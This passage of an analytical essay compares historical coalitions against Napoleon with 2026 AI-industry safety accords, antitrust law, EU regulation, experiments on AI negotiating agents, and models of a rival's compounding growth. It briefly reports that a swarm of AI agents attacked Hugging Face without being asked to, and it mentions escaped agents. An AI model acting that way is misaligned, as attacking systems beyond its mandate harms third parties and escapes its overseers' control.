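| Sixth, 1813–1814 | Austria joined in August 1813, and the allies then stayed together | France lost its empire, and Napoleon abdicated |

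The early coalitions against France had trouble because their members wanted different things. Britain cared most about keeping France out of the Low Countries, while Prussia, Russia and Austria cared at least as much about Poland, which they were dividing among themselves. In April 1794 Britain agreed to pay for about 62,000 Prussian soldiers to fight France. Prussia used few of them as Britain had intended and sent other troops east to secure its share of Poland. Britain stopped paying in October, and Prussia made peace with France the following April.

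From 1805 to 1809, free riding and poor timing hurt the coalitions against Napoleon more. Prussia let Austria and Russia fight in 1805, and Austria let Prussia and Russia fight a year later, so Napoleon could defeat them one at a time. Even allies that had signed an agreement often failed to bring their armies together in time. A delay of a few weeks was enough to lose a war, because Napoleon could attack one ally before the next arrived.

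French gains compounded for about 20 years. Each victory gave France money and conscripts from the losers, and around half of the roughly 600,000 soldiers Napoleon led into Russia in 1812 came from outside France, including troops from Prussia and Austria. But expansion also created opponents. The occupation of Spain from 1808 kept hundreds of thousands of French soldiers busy, and Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia. Prussia and Austria changed sides only after that defeat, so the coalition that finally succeeded formed when France was already weakening.

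The allies could still have split up, because Austria was willing to leave Napoleon on the throne of a smaller France, while the Russian emperor wanted to march on Paris. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont on 9 March 1814, though they dated it 1 March. Each promised to keep 150,000 soldiers in the field and not to make a separate peace, and the alliance was to last 20 years. Britain also promised the other three £5 million for that year. The allied armies entered Paris three weeks after the signing.

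The treaty combined several remedies for the problems that had ended earlier coalitions. Equal quotas of soldiers made free riding easier to detect, and a ban on separate peace was meant to discourage defection. Britain, the richest member, paid more than an equal share. Napoleon's rejection of peace terms had also helped by showing the more cautious allies that they could not expect to reach a separate settlement with him.

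The four powers put off settling their quarrels over Poland and Saxony until after the war, as Christiano suggested people could do with disagreements about goals. By January 1815 these disputes were so serious that Austria and Britain signed a secret defensive treaty with France, their recent enemy, against Prussia and Russia. The powers soon compromised, and they united again when Napoleon returned to France that March.

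### What these wars cannot show about growth

Conquest usually changes the balance between a rival and a coalition much faster than economic growth does. Suppose five states each have 20% of total resources. If one conquers another without loss, it has 40% and the other three have 60%. A state whose economy grows by 10% a year while the other four grow by 3% would need about 15 years to reach the same ratio.

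Falling behind economically would also alarm states less than conquest does. When a state is conquered, its neighbours can see what awaits them. After 15 years of slower growth, each of the other four would still be more than 50% richer than when it started. Some might be trading profitably with the faster-growing state and have good reason not to offend it. No event like an invasion would mark the date by which they had to act. States might therefore be even slower to unite against an economic rival than they were against Qin or Napoleon.

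Other differences make economic competition less dangerous than war. A state that stays out of a military coalition can lose everything in a few weeks, but one that falls behind economically keeps what it has and can still join later. An economic rival also cannot seize its neighbours' resources to grow faster, as Qin and France did. However, a rival that grows by investing well does not need to risk its gains in a campaign like Napoleon's invasion of Russia. The alliance against Napoleon succeeded after he had made that mistake, and a coalition cannot rely on an economic rival to make a similar one.

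## How long AI developers and governments have taken to agree

In the second half of 2026, the largest American AI companies bargained with one another and with the US government over how carefully and how fast to build more powerful systems. The heads of rival companies endorsed the same aim within a day and signed a common text 17 days later. By early December they had added deadlines to the text, but nobody had the power to punish a company that missed them.

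| Date | What happened | What it bound anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | A public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appears | Nothing |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief calls for slower progress, and three rivals agree | Nothing jointly, though Anthropic and OpenAI each promise to admit outside evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies and President Trump sign an accord | Voluntary safety controls, with no penalties |
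| 30 November | Anthropic's chief and OpenAI publish different plans | Nothing jointly |
| 3 December | The companies and officials set deadlines | The same voluntary controls, now with dates |
| 31 December | Each company is due to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor | No penalty for lateness |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are due | No penalty for lateness |

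### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing AI development because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

He proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that others could check its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for anyone else.

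In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) timed the replies to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, had stayed out of earlier calls but wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed after two and a half hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind after nine. Altman also promised to admit evaluators.

Agreement came quickly partly because nobody had specified how much of a slowdown would be enough. The companies also shared a reason to look cautious, as congressional elections were 51 days away and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

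### An accord without a speed limit

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September, along with OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

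None of these promises limits how fast a company may improve its models, a limit the chiefs had endorsed 17 days earlier. The accord also sets no penalties and does not say who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories could agree on the text so soon because it postponed the hard questions.

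On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates for two of their existing commitments. CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the later date. The companies therefore took 65 days after the signing to agree on dates. If they keep to the timetable, the auditors will start about three months after the signing.

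### Who decides when to stop

The two proposals of 30 November have much in common. Both would require a developer to show that its safeguards are good enough before it builds a model beyond some threshold of capability, and neither would halt development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted Congress to impose this on everyone. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he asked for risk assessments before training, tests by government agencies or licensed auditors, and a regulator that could block dangerous releases. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted states to be able to pass stricter laws.

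OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and raising the limits as safety methods improve. It relied on shared standards among developers but did not specify who would enforce them. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the central difference is that decisions rest with the law in Amodei's plan and with an agreement among laboratories in OpenAI's.

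The companies also need a common way to measure their models. OpenAI proposed combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently and that it misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Amodei still welcomed it as a step towards a shared measure. Oil companies had a similar problem when their engineers disagreed about the same rock. A laboratory that would reach a threshold first has a reason to dispute how the others measure progress towards it.

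NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued for common standards partly because it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules. Evaluators inside each company could give the others this private information if they were allowed to share it.

### Why the companies did not simply sign a pause

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually condemn such agreements without asking whether they had a good purpose. The Supreme Court also rejected the argument that competition itself endangers the public, in a case about engineers who refused to bid against one another on price.

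A company that pauses on its own breaks no such rule, because it has made no agreement. The legal risk grows as companies add the features that would make a joint pause work, such as notifying one another, verifying compliance and punishing defectors, because those features are also evidence of an agreement. Penalty clauses like those Coase proposed would therefore make a pause legally riskier to sign.

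Felstead considers a middle course in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who decides when all of them must pause. He thinks a court would view this more favorably, but one company's failed test would still stop another from selling its product. If Congress required companies to stop at certain thresholds, the legal problem would largely disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

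The companies disagreed about how much they needed the government's help. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei had written that some useful coordination was legally difficult and needed government support. Both can be right, because a company can improve its own safeguards without permission, while a joint limit on speed needs an agreement. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants to make AI companies liable for the harm their agents do, rejected an exemption. He also opposes letting the companies write the rules or collude "any further", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

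### What Anthropic did without an agreement

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In November it dropped that condition and delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

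Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Smaller experiments continued, though, and made up some of the lost time.

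Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before it sold shares to the public. The critic believes the company did postpone something, since it would face legal risk for a false statement to investors, but Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

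OpenAI had also acted alone in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models and spoke of a "real competitive cost". Both companies benefited from stopping, since stolen weights or another escaped agent would hurt them directly. They resemble the members of Olson's groups who gain enough to act alone. Neither case shows that a company would accept a delay whose benefits went mostly to others, or one lasting years.

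### One objection in the Senate

Congress could make the promises binding, but its own talks stalled. By 11 September, senators from the two parties were disagreeing about how far a safety bill should go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election.

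Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, then tried to pass his own bill to make safety reviews mandatory. The Senate can approve a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked the bill, although two of Warner's other bills passed. The blocked bill can still pass by the ordinary route, but that takes time for debate and usually 60 of the 100 votes to end the debate.

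The Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. To pass a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to end debate, and a two-thirds majority in both chambers if Trump, who has repeatedly rejected more regulation, vetoed it. They also disagreed among themselves, with some incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. But Ted Cruz, a leading Republican on technology policy, said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

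American states have moved faster than Congress. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, a year after its governor vetoed a stronger bill.

### Europe's law and its moving dates

The European Union has gone furthest towards a general enforceable law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force a little over 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. No single country could veto it, because the member states can approve such a law with the votes of 15 of the 27 governments if those 15 represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

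OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal had hardly dealt with general-purpose models, so the negotiators had to add rules for them. Late in the talks, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect their own young companies. The European Parliament also wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, while governments wanted exceptions for the police. The negotiators settled both disputes in three days of talks in December 2023.

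The delay continued after the EU's AI Act entered into force. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. The postponement also gives companies a reason to lobby for another one instead of preparing to comply.

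The EU's bans on the most dangerous uses took effect in February 2025, before the slowest parts of the law. The Act is far broader than the American accord, and a narrower law might have taken less time.

### How much time China allows

An American agreement can slow only American companies. Amodei accepted that they could not slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he put the lead at 6 to 12 months most of the time. Even a perfect agreement among American companies would therefore gain at most one year, the low end of what he wanted.

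Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concludes that an international deal is probably necessary because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and would negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Those restrictions lengthen the American lead, which allows more time for a slowdown, but they may also make China less willing to deal.

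When President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the American account called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese statement called an AI dialogue. Neither the hotline nor the dialogue requires anyone to limit a model. Amodei thought the easiest next step would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

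### What six companies can settle for everyone else

The companies that signed the accord had advantages that a broader coalition would lack. There were only six, and each already had a chief executive or president who could commit it in an afternoon. They promised to do similar things separately, so they did not have to divide a common pool or agree on what AI should eventually be for. Owners who want different futures would have to do both, so the 17 days between Amodei's essay and the accord are probably close to the shortest time in which such owners could sign anything.

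Six companies can help people outside their agreement by guarding their models well, so that fewer criminals and rogue agents get hold of powerful AI, and by testing verification methods that a wider agreement could copy. But they cannot bind Chinese developers or companies that start later, and they did not negotiate on behalf of the people whose work or safety depends on what they build. Several of those people's representatives, including Warner and Hawley, objected to terms that suited the companies. A small group can therefore start a coalition quickly, but others still have to join it or pass a law that binds them. Neither had happened by the time the American companies set their deadlines.

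## Whether AI negotiators shorten the delay

Oil companies, creditors and governments negotiated through people, who can attend one meeting at a time and may need weeks to draft a contract. AI agents could do much of this work in minutes, which would shorten any delay caused by slow work. But many of the parties in those cases delayed because they gained by refusing, and AI agents could refuse for the same reason.

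### What agents could make cheaper

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, describes what might follow if everyone had an AI agent that knew their preferences. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma charges delivery trucks a fee for diesel fumes on the family's street. Each truck's agent pays the fee or takes another route, whichever is cheaper. Such a deal is worth too little for people to negotiate themselves. Krier also thinks that the agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could form a bargaining coalition in a nanosecond.

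Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to reduce the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. They are more cautious about the net effect on welfare, which they call an empirical question.

A coalition of AI owners would save more on some costs than on others:

- An organiser could send terms to 99 owners on the same day and redraft them overnight after each round of objections.
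- In Dixit and Olson's example, even a small cost of attending the meeting kept everyone at home. Agents that attend for nothing would remove this cost, but the project would still usually fail because of free riding.
- Owners who contribute a tenth of their resources at a time need ten rounds of checking. If each check takes a month, the exchange lasts most of a year. If agents can check in a day, it lasts ten days.

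Agents also need to know what their owners want. Shahidi and colleagues compare someone selling a house, who cares mainly about price and speed, with someone buying one, who may care about dozens of things. Small errors in describing so many preferences can add up. An owner who pools computing power for a share of the output is like the seller, while an owner deciding what the coalition should do with the long-run future is like the buyer but may not yet know what she wants. So agents would probably help most with the early bargain over resources that Christiano recommended.

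Agents must also know when to consult their owners. A company's agent could negotiate a pooling agreement overnight, but the board would still want to read it. If each round of talks takes a month to approve, faster drafting saves little time.

### Why cheaper talk can prolong a standoff

In a war of attrition, lowering the cost of waiting lengthens the expected wait. Suppose each of two sides would gain 10 if the other conceded, and each loses 1 a year in income and pays 0.5 a year in lawyers' fees until one of them concedes. The expected wait is 3.3 years. If AI agents replace the lawyers at no cost, it rises to 5 years.

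Shahidi and colleagues expect something similar. People want to finish negotiating because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can bargain for longer and with many parties at once. It can also start earlier, as in their example of an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. If agents began before anyone knew which owner would be ahead, the early start could help a coalition a great deal, as it helped the oil companies on federal land.

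Easier communication does not give anyone a reason to be honest, either. Agents could collect claims from all ten thousand neighbours of the polluting plant in a second, but an agent that faithfully served an unharmed resident would still falsely claim that she was harmed. For two parties, at least, the loss from private information is limited. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible procedure always captures at least half of the gains from trade.

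To deal with holdouts, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the least she would accept from a developer, and software combines the answers into a single offer that pays everyone the same price. He argues that overstating one's minimum can only prevent a deal, because it does not raise one's own payment. That is true if somebody else sets the price, but if the price must satisfy every homeowner, the highest minimum sets it. Suppose nine owners would sell for 100, the tenth would sell for 120, and the developer would pay each of them up to 150. If the tenth owner enters 140 instead of 120, the price rises to 140 and she gets 20 more.

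If the developer names the price instead, each homeowner does best by being honest. But then a single owner whose true minimum is 160 can block the project. The club could let a majority bind her, as Oklahoma did with oil companies, but only if she had agreed beforehand or someone could force her to comply.

Krier's other remedy is an annual tax on the price an owner claims, which makes exaggeration expensive. A similar tax helped buyers assemble land in the experiment by DeSantis and colleagues. A coalition that vetoed a project would also have to compensate the people harmed by the veto. Owners in different countries lack an authority that can impose these rules. Krier accepts that the state must enforce agreements between agents, that a government can break its own promises, and that nobody can put a price on a risk such as an engineered pandemic.

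Some of the effort that agents save was useful. A reader commenting on Krier's essay points out that overcoming an obstacle can show how much someone wants something. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which AI has made so easy to write that they can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. An organiser who spends months preparing a coalition proposal shows that she is serious. If proposals took no effort, owners might get thousands and have little reason to study any of them.

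### Commitments that others can verify

Agents could do more about broken promises and hidden facts. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a neutral system holds a payment and releases it once the other side has delivered. This would work well for money and for computing time that members supply in instalments, but badly for control of a joint project, because escrow cannot take back the knowledge or power a member has gained.

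Shahidi and colleagues describe agents that commit in advance to protect what they learn. A job applicant might avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of how the employer will react. If both sides bind their agents to raise every permissible question and disclose only the relevant answers, the question reveals nothing about her. Owners of secret AI models could similarly let an agent that both sides trusted examine a laboratory's unpublished technology, report only whether it was worth the asking price, and then delete everything else. The buyer would not have to fear that the laboratory was selling because the technology was poor. Oil companies might have agreed on shares sooner if such an agent had read their drilling records.

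An inspector can check facts about a model or an oil field, but it would have much more trouble finding the least an owner would accept, because the owner can give her agent a false figure.

Commitment might also reduce free riding. If group members could verifiably bind their agents to abandon a project unless everyone signed, nobody could refuse and count on the others to go ahead.

The ability to bind an agent also helps a party that wants to hold out. Suppose two owners are dividing 100, and each can bind an agent either to insist on 70 or to settle for as little as 30. If one insists, she gets 70 and the other gets 30. If neither does, they split the money equally, and if both do, there is no deal. In the equilibrium where both owners use the same strategy, each insists 40% of the time, so the deal fails 16% of the time. Without the ability to bind their agents, they could have split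 the money and lost nothing.

An owner who can rewrite her agent's instructions is also not really bound by them. To make the commitment credible, she would have to give up the power to correct the agent. Dai saw much the same obstacle to merging AI systems that remain under their owners' control.

### A mediator that drafts the compromise

Owners could let one AI system propose terms to all of them instead of negotiating through their own agents. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) simulated such a mediator in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*. Each simulated voter began as a coalition of one, with an ideal sentence of up to 15 words about how to deal with global warming.

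In each round, the mediator chose two coalitions with similar positions and asked a language model for sentences that combined the two positions. Software converted every sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. The mediator then proposed the sentence closest to the average of the two positions, giving the larger coalition more weight. Voters accepted if the proposal was closer to their ideal than the status quo, and those who accepted formed a new coalition. The process ended when one coalition contained a majority of voters.

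| How the mediator chose its sentence | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| Best of ten suggestions from the language model, with three different prompts | 4.8 to 5.5 |
| A single suggestion from the language model | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

Well-drafted proposals cut the number of rounds by nearly 90% compared with random ones. But some runs did not finish within 10,000 rounds. This happened when members could leave a coalition only if enough fellow members approved, and voters never accepted anything worse for them than the status quo. In a companion simulation where voters chose a point on a map, the number of rounds rose in proportion to the number of voters.

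The mediator's task was easier because it knew every voter's ideal and because voters accepted anything better than the status quo instead of holding out for a better offer. Briman and colleagues leave voters who lie about their preferences to future work.

Voters can gain by lying about their ideals. Suppose two voters on a line have ideals at 40 and 60, and the status quo is at 0. If both report honestly, the compromise is the midpoint, 50. If the second voter claims an ideal of 80, the midpoint moves to 60, her true ideal. The first voter still accepts, because 60 is closer to his ideal than 0 is. But if she claims 140, the midpoint moves to 90 and he refuses. A mediator working with such reports would need more rounds and might never find terms that both accept.

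The simulation also stopped once a majority had formed. In Briman and colleagues' three-voter example, two voters unite in the first round and the process ends with the third outside. That is quick for a coalition that can act without everyone, but it does not show how long unanimous agreement would take.

### How agents bargain with one another

In the largest recent experiment with available agreement rates, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew how strong demand was bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before accounting for the time they took.

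The AI negotiators took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational players would have needed 1.25. At the rates of loss that Liang and Xu assumed, the negotiators lost 21% to 34% of the surplus to this delay. Those rates are a stress test, not an estimate of actual losses. The extra rounds hardly matter if each takes a few seconds, but if owners need a month to approve each round, agreement takes about three months instead of a little over five weeks.

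More capable models took longer but made better deals. The strongest models averaged 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9% of the surplus, compared with 2.75 rounds and 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A high agreement rate can therefore include deals that one side should have refused.

Owners can also tell their agents how patient to be, regardless of how much delay would hurt the owners themselves. In Liang and Xu's experiment, these instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the surplus. An owner who tells her agent to act patiently may get better terms, although the best instruction depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. The agents bargained for longer when Liang and Xu did not tell them that the deal would lose value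 over time.

The choice of model also affected the division of the surplus. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer got 70% of the surplus on average with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what to sell, at what price and in what style, and a customised agent then haggled for them. Two of the four markets ran entirely on the stronger model, Opus, and two mixed it with the smaller Haiku. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. An owner who expects a worse deal because her agent is weaker may prefer to negotiate in person, or may first demand that both sides use the same model.

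Training and competition do not remove every failure. Even the strongest agents in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) failed to realise some gains from trade, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would suggest. Liang and Xu cite *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which AI buyers and sellers bargained over real consumer products, as a warning of anomalies and financial losses.

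Nearly all of these experiments pair two agents. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that studies with two or three agents cannot show how larger groups form coalitions. The closest evidence on groups comes from *DPBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the dining philosophers problem from computer science. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat.

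In the dining philosophers problem, agents that could exchange one batch of messages before acting still deadlocked in 86.7% of runs, not significantly less often than agents that could not. The agents never deadlocked when the prompt gave them a rule about the order in which to take forks, or made some behave differently from others. Four of the six agents also avoided deadlock when the philosophers acted one at a time. So a good rule helped far more than a chance to talk. Owners with different goals would have to agree on the rule first, and each would prefer one that let her go before the others.

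### Bargaining with someone labelled an AI

People may also treat a negotiator differently if they think it is a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people in 776 groups of three. Each group divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could settle the division by holding the same proposal for ten seconds. A point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over 120 seconds. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, so the experiment measures reactions to the label, not how well AI agents bargain.

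The groups settled quickly. Points were still worth about £0.21 on average at agreement, which implies that players took about 22 seconds, including the compulsory ten. Delay therefore cost them about 18% of the prize. Only 60 of roughly 21,900 individual results came from rounds that ended without a deal. In Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker's experiments, waiting cost nothing and many pairs agreed in the last seconds. Godazgar's players could see the prize shrinking on their screens, whereas the owners of AI may have only a rough idea of what a month of delay costs them.

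The players also needed only two of the three to agree, so nobody had a veto. Even so, 58% of agreements included all three players, but the last to join got about 2.6 points fewer than the first. In the land example, by contrast, the last owner to sell does best.

In groups with both labels, players shown to the others as AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. They were part of the final agreement slightly less often (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. The penalty was about as large when the instructions said that the AI was acting for a person. An owner who expected such treatment would have a reason to keep a human negotiator, and would then lose some of the speed that AI agents offer. The experiment used a small online game with American participants. People may become less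 wary as they gain experience with AI negotiators, though the gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

### The rival has the same tools

A unified bloc could also use AI agents to monitor its copies, pass information between them and plan joint work. If both sides become faster, the coalition might be no better off against the bloc.

AI agents help the coalition catch up with the bloc only as far as the coalition's delays come from the time and effort of talking, and the records of oil fields and land purchases suggest that much of the delay has other causes. The usual argument that agents help the coalition more is that the bloc had less friction to remove. Suppose friction keeps the coalition 30% below what it could produce and the bloc 5% below. If agents halve both losses, the coalition's output rises from 70% to 85% of its potential, while the bloc's rises only from 95% to 97.5%.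 But this assumes that agents reduce every kind of friction equally. If 20 of the coalition's 30 points come from holding out and free riding, and agents halve only the other 10, its output rises only to 75%.

The bloc can also use AI negotiators against the coalition. Qin used one envoy to break up an alliance, and a modern rival could have agents make a separate offer to every coalition member at the same time, then repeat and adjust the offers at almost no cost. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one party may create many false identities, which are harder to detect when agents negotiate. A rival could join a coalition's talks under several names and vote against every compromise. The coalition would have to verify its members before it could trust a quick vote.

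AI that speeds up negotiation may also speed up the rival's growth. If AI agents cut the talks from twelve months to six but the rival grows three times as fast, the rival grows more in those six months than it would have in twelve at its original rate.

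## What a delay costs when a rival's resources compound

A coalition that takes three years to bargain keeps its share of total resources if its rival grows only as fast as its members do. But if the rival's resources double every four months and the members' double every year, a rival that began with 1% of the total has 39% by the time they sign. The share lost to a delay therefore depends on both growth rates and the length of the talks, and there is much less evidence about future growth rates than about past talks.

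### The growth gap and the delay

Suppose a rival owns *R* and everyone else together owns *C*. If their resources grow at steady rates *r* and *c*, the rival has *R*e^(*rT*) after *T* years and the others have *C*e^(*cT*). Dividing one by the other gives

rival ÷ everyone else = (*R* ÷ *C*) × e^((*r* − *c*) × *T*)

Only the product of the growth gap, *r* − *c*, and the delay matters, so a gap twice as large does the same damage in half the time. If the gap is zero, a delay of any length leaves the ratio unchanged, though the members still go without the surplus during the talks.

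Suppose a rival starts with 1% of all resources, so the ratio of its resources to everyone else's is 1 to 99. If the rival's resources double every year and the others' double every three years, they grow at continuous annual rates of 0.69 and 0.23, a gap of 0.46. After two years the ratio has grown by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, and the rival holds 2.5% of the total. It catches up with everyone else combined after 9.9 years, when the ratio has grown 99-fold. If the rival's resources double every four months and the others' double every year, the gap is 1.39, and the rival holds 14% after two years and half after 3.3 years.

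| Rival's resources | Everyone else's | Rival's share after 2 years | Years until it has 10% | Years until it has half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 3% a year | Grow 3% a year | 1% | Never | Never |
| Grow 10% a year | Grow 3% a year | 1.1% | 36 | 70 |
| Double every year | Double every 3 years | 2.5% | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Double every 4 months | Double every year | 14% | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The window depends less on the rival's starting share than on the growth gap. A rival that starts with 10% instead of 1% needs 4.8 years to reach half in the third row and 1.6 years in the fourth, so a tenfold error in the starting share changes the window by a factor of about two, while a threefold error in the growth gap changes it by a factor of three.

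The last two rows describe a world that AI has already transformed. Countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years, according to Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, imagines 100 million AI workers, each able to do any job a person can, whose number doubles every year. He argues that in standard economic models, output would soon roughly double every year as well. Slow adoption would not change this for long. After five years the economy could produce 32 times as much as at the start, so firms that used only a small fraction of this potential would still have more than doubled output. But if everybody can hire these workers, everybody grows faster, and the gap between them may be no larger than it is today.

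### What the members do after they sign

The formula gives the rival's share on the day of the agreement. Its final share also depends on how fast the coalition grows afterwards. Members might grow faster by sharing models and research, much as oil companies that run a field as a single unit avoid drilling wells to guard their boundaries.

Suppose that in the fast case they sign after two years, when the rival has 14%. If the coalition then doubles every four months, as the rival does, the rival keeps its 14% permanently. If the coalition doubles every three months, it needs four more years to push the rival back to 1%. If it doubles only every six months, the rival's share keeps growing and reaches half 4.6 years after the talks began. Signing on the first day would have postponed parity to 6.6 years but not prevented it, so in this case each year of delay brings parity forward by a year.

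A delay therefore does the most lasting damage when the coalition can match its rival's growth but not exceed it. A coalition that can grow faster eventually recovers, unless the remaining resources are divided up first. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that held 90% of world output for a few years could use its lead to claim most of the rest of the solar system. Others might later copy its technology and match its growth, but they would not get those resources back.

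### When larger groups grow faster

So far each side's growth rate has been fixed. If growth rates instead rise with size, a small rival is at a disadvantage against a large coalition, but not against its members if they stay separate.

Suppose 100 groups, one of them the rival, start with one unit of resources each. Each would take about a year to double alone, and a group's growth rate rises with the tenth root of its size. If they stay separate, they all grow at the same rate and the rival keeps exactly 1%, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies. But a united group with 99 units would grow 1.58 times as fast as a group with one. After a year it would be 3.2 times its original size, compared with about twice if its members had stayed separate, and the rival's share would have fallen to 0.64%. A year of talks would therefore leave the members with about a third less than they could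 have owned. They may not notice the loss, because their combined share would still be 99%.

Equal size protects the groups only while the sizes really are equal. In Davidson's version, a country's growth rate is directly proportional to its output, which gives

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

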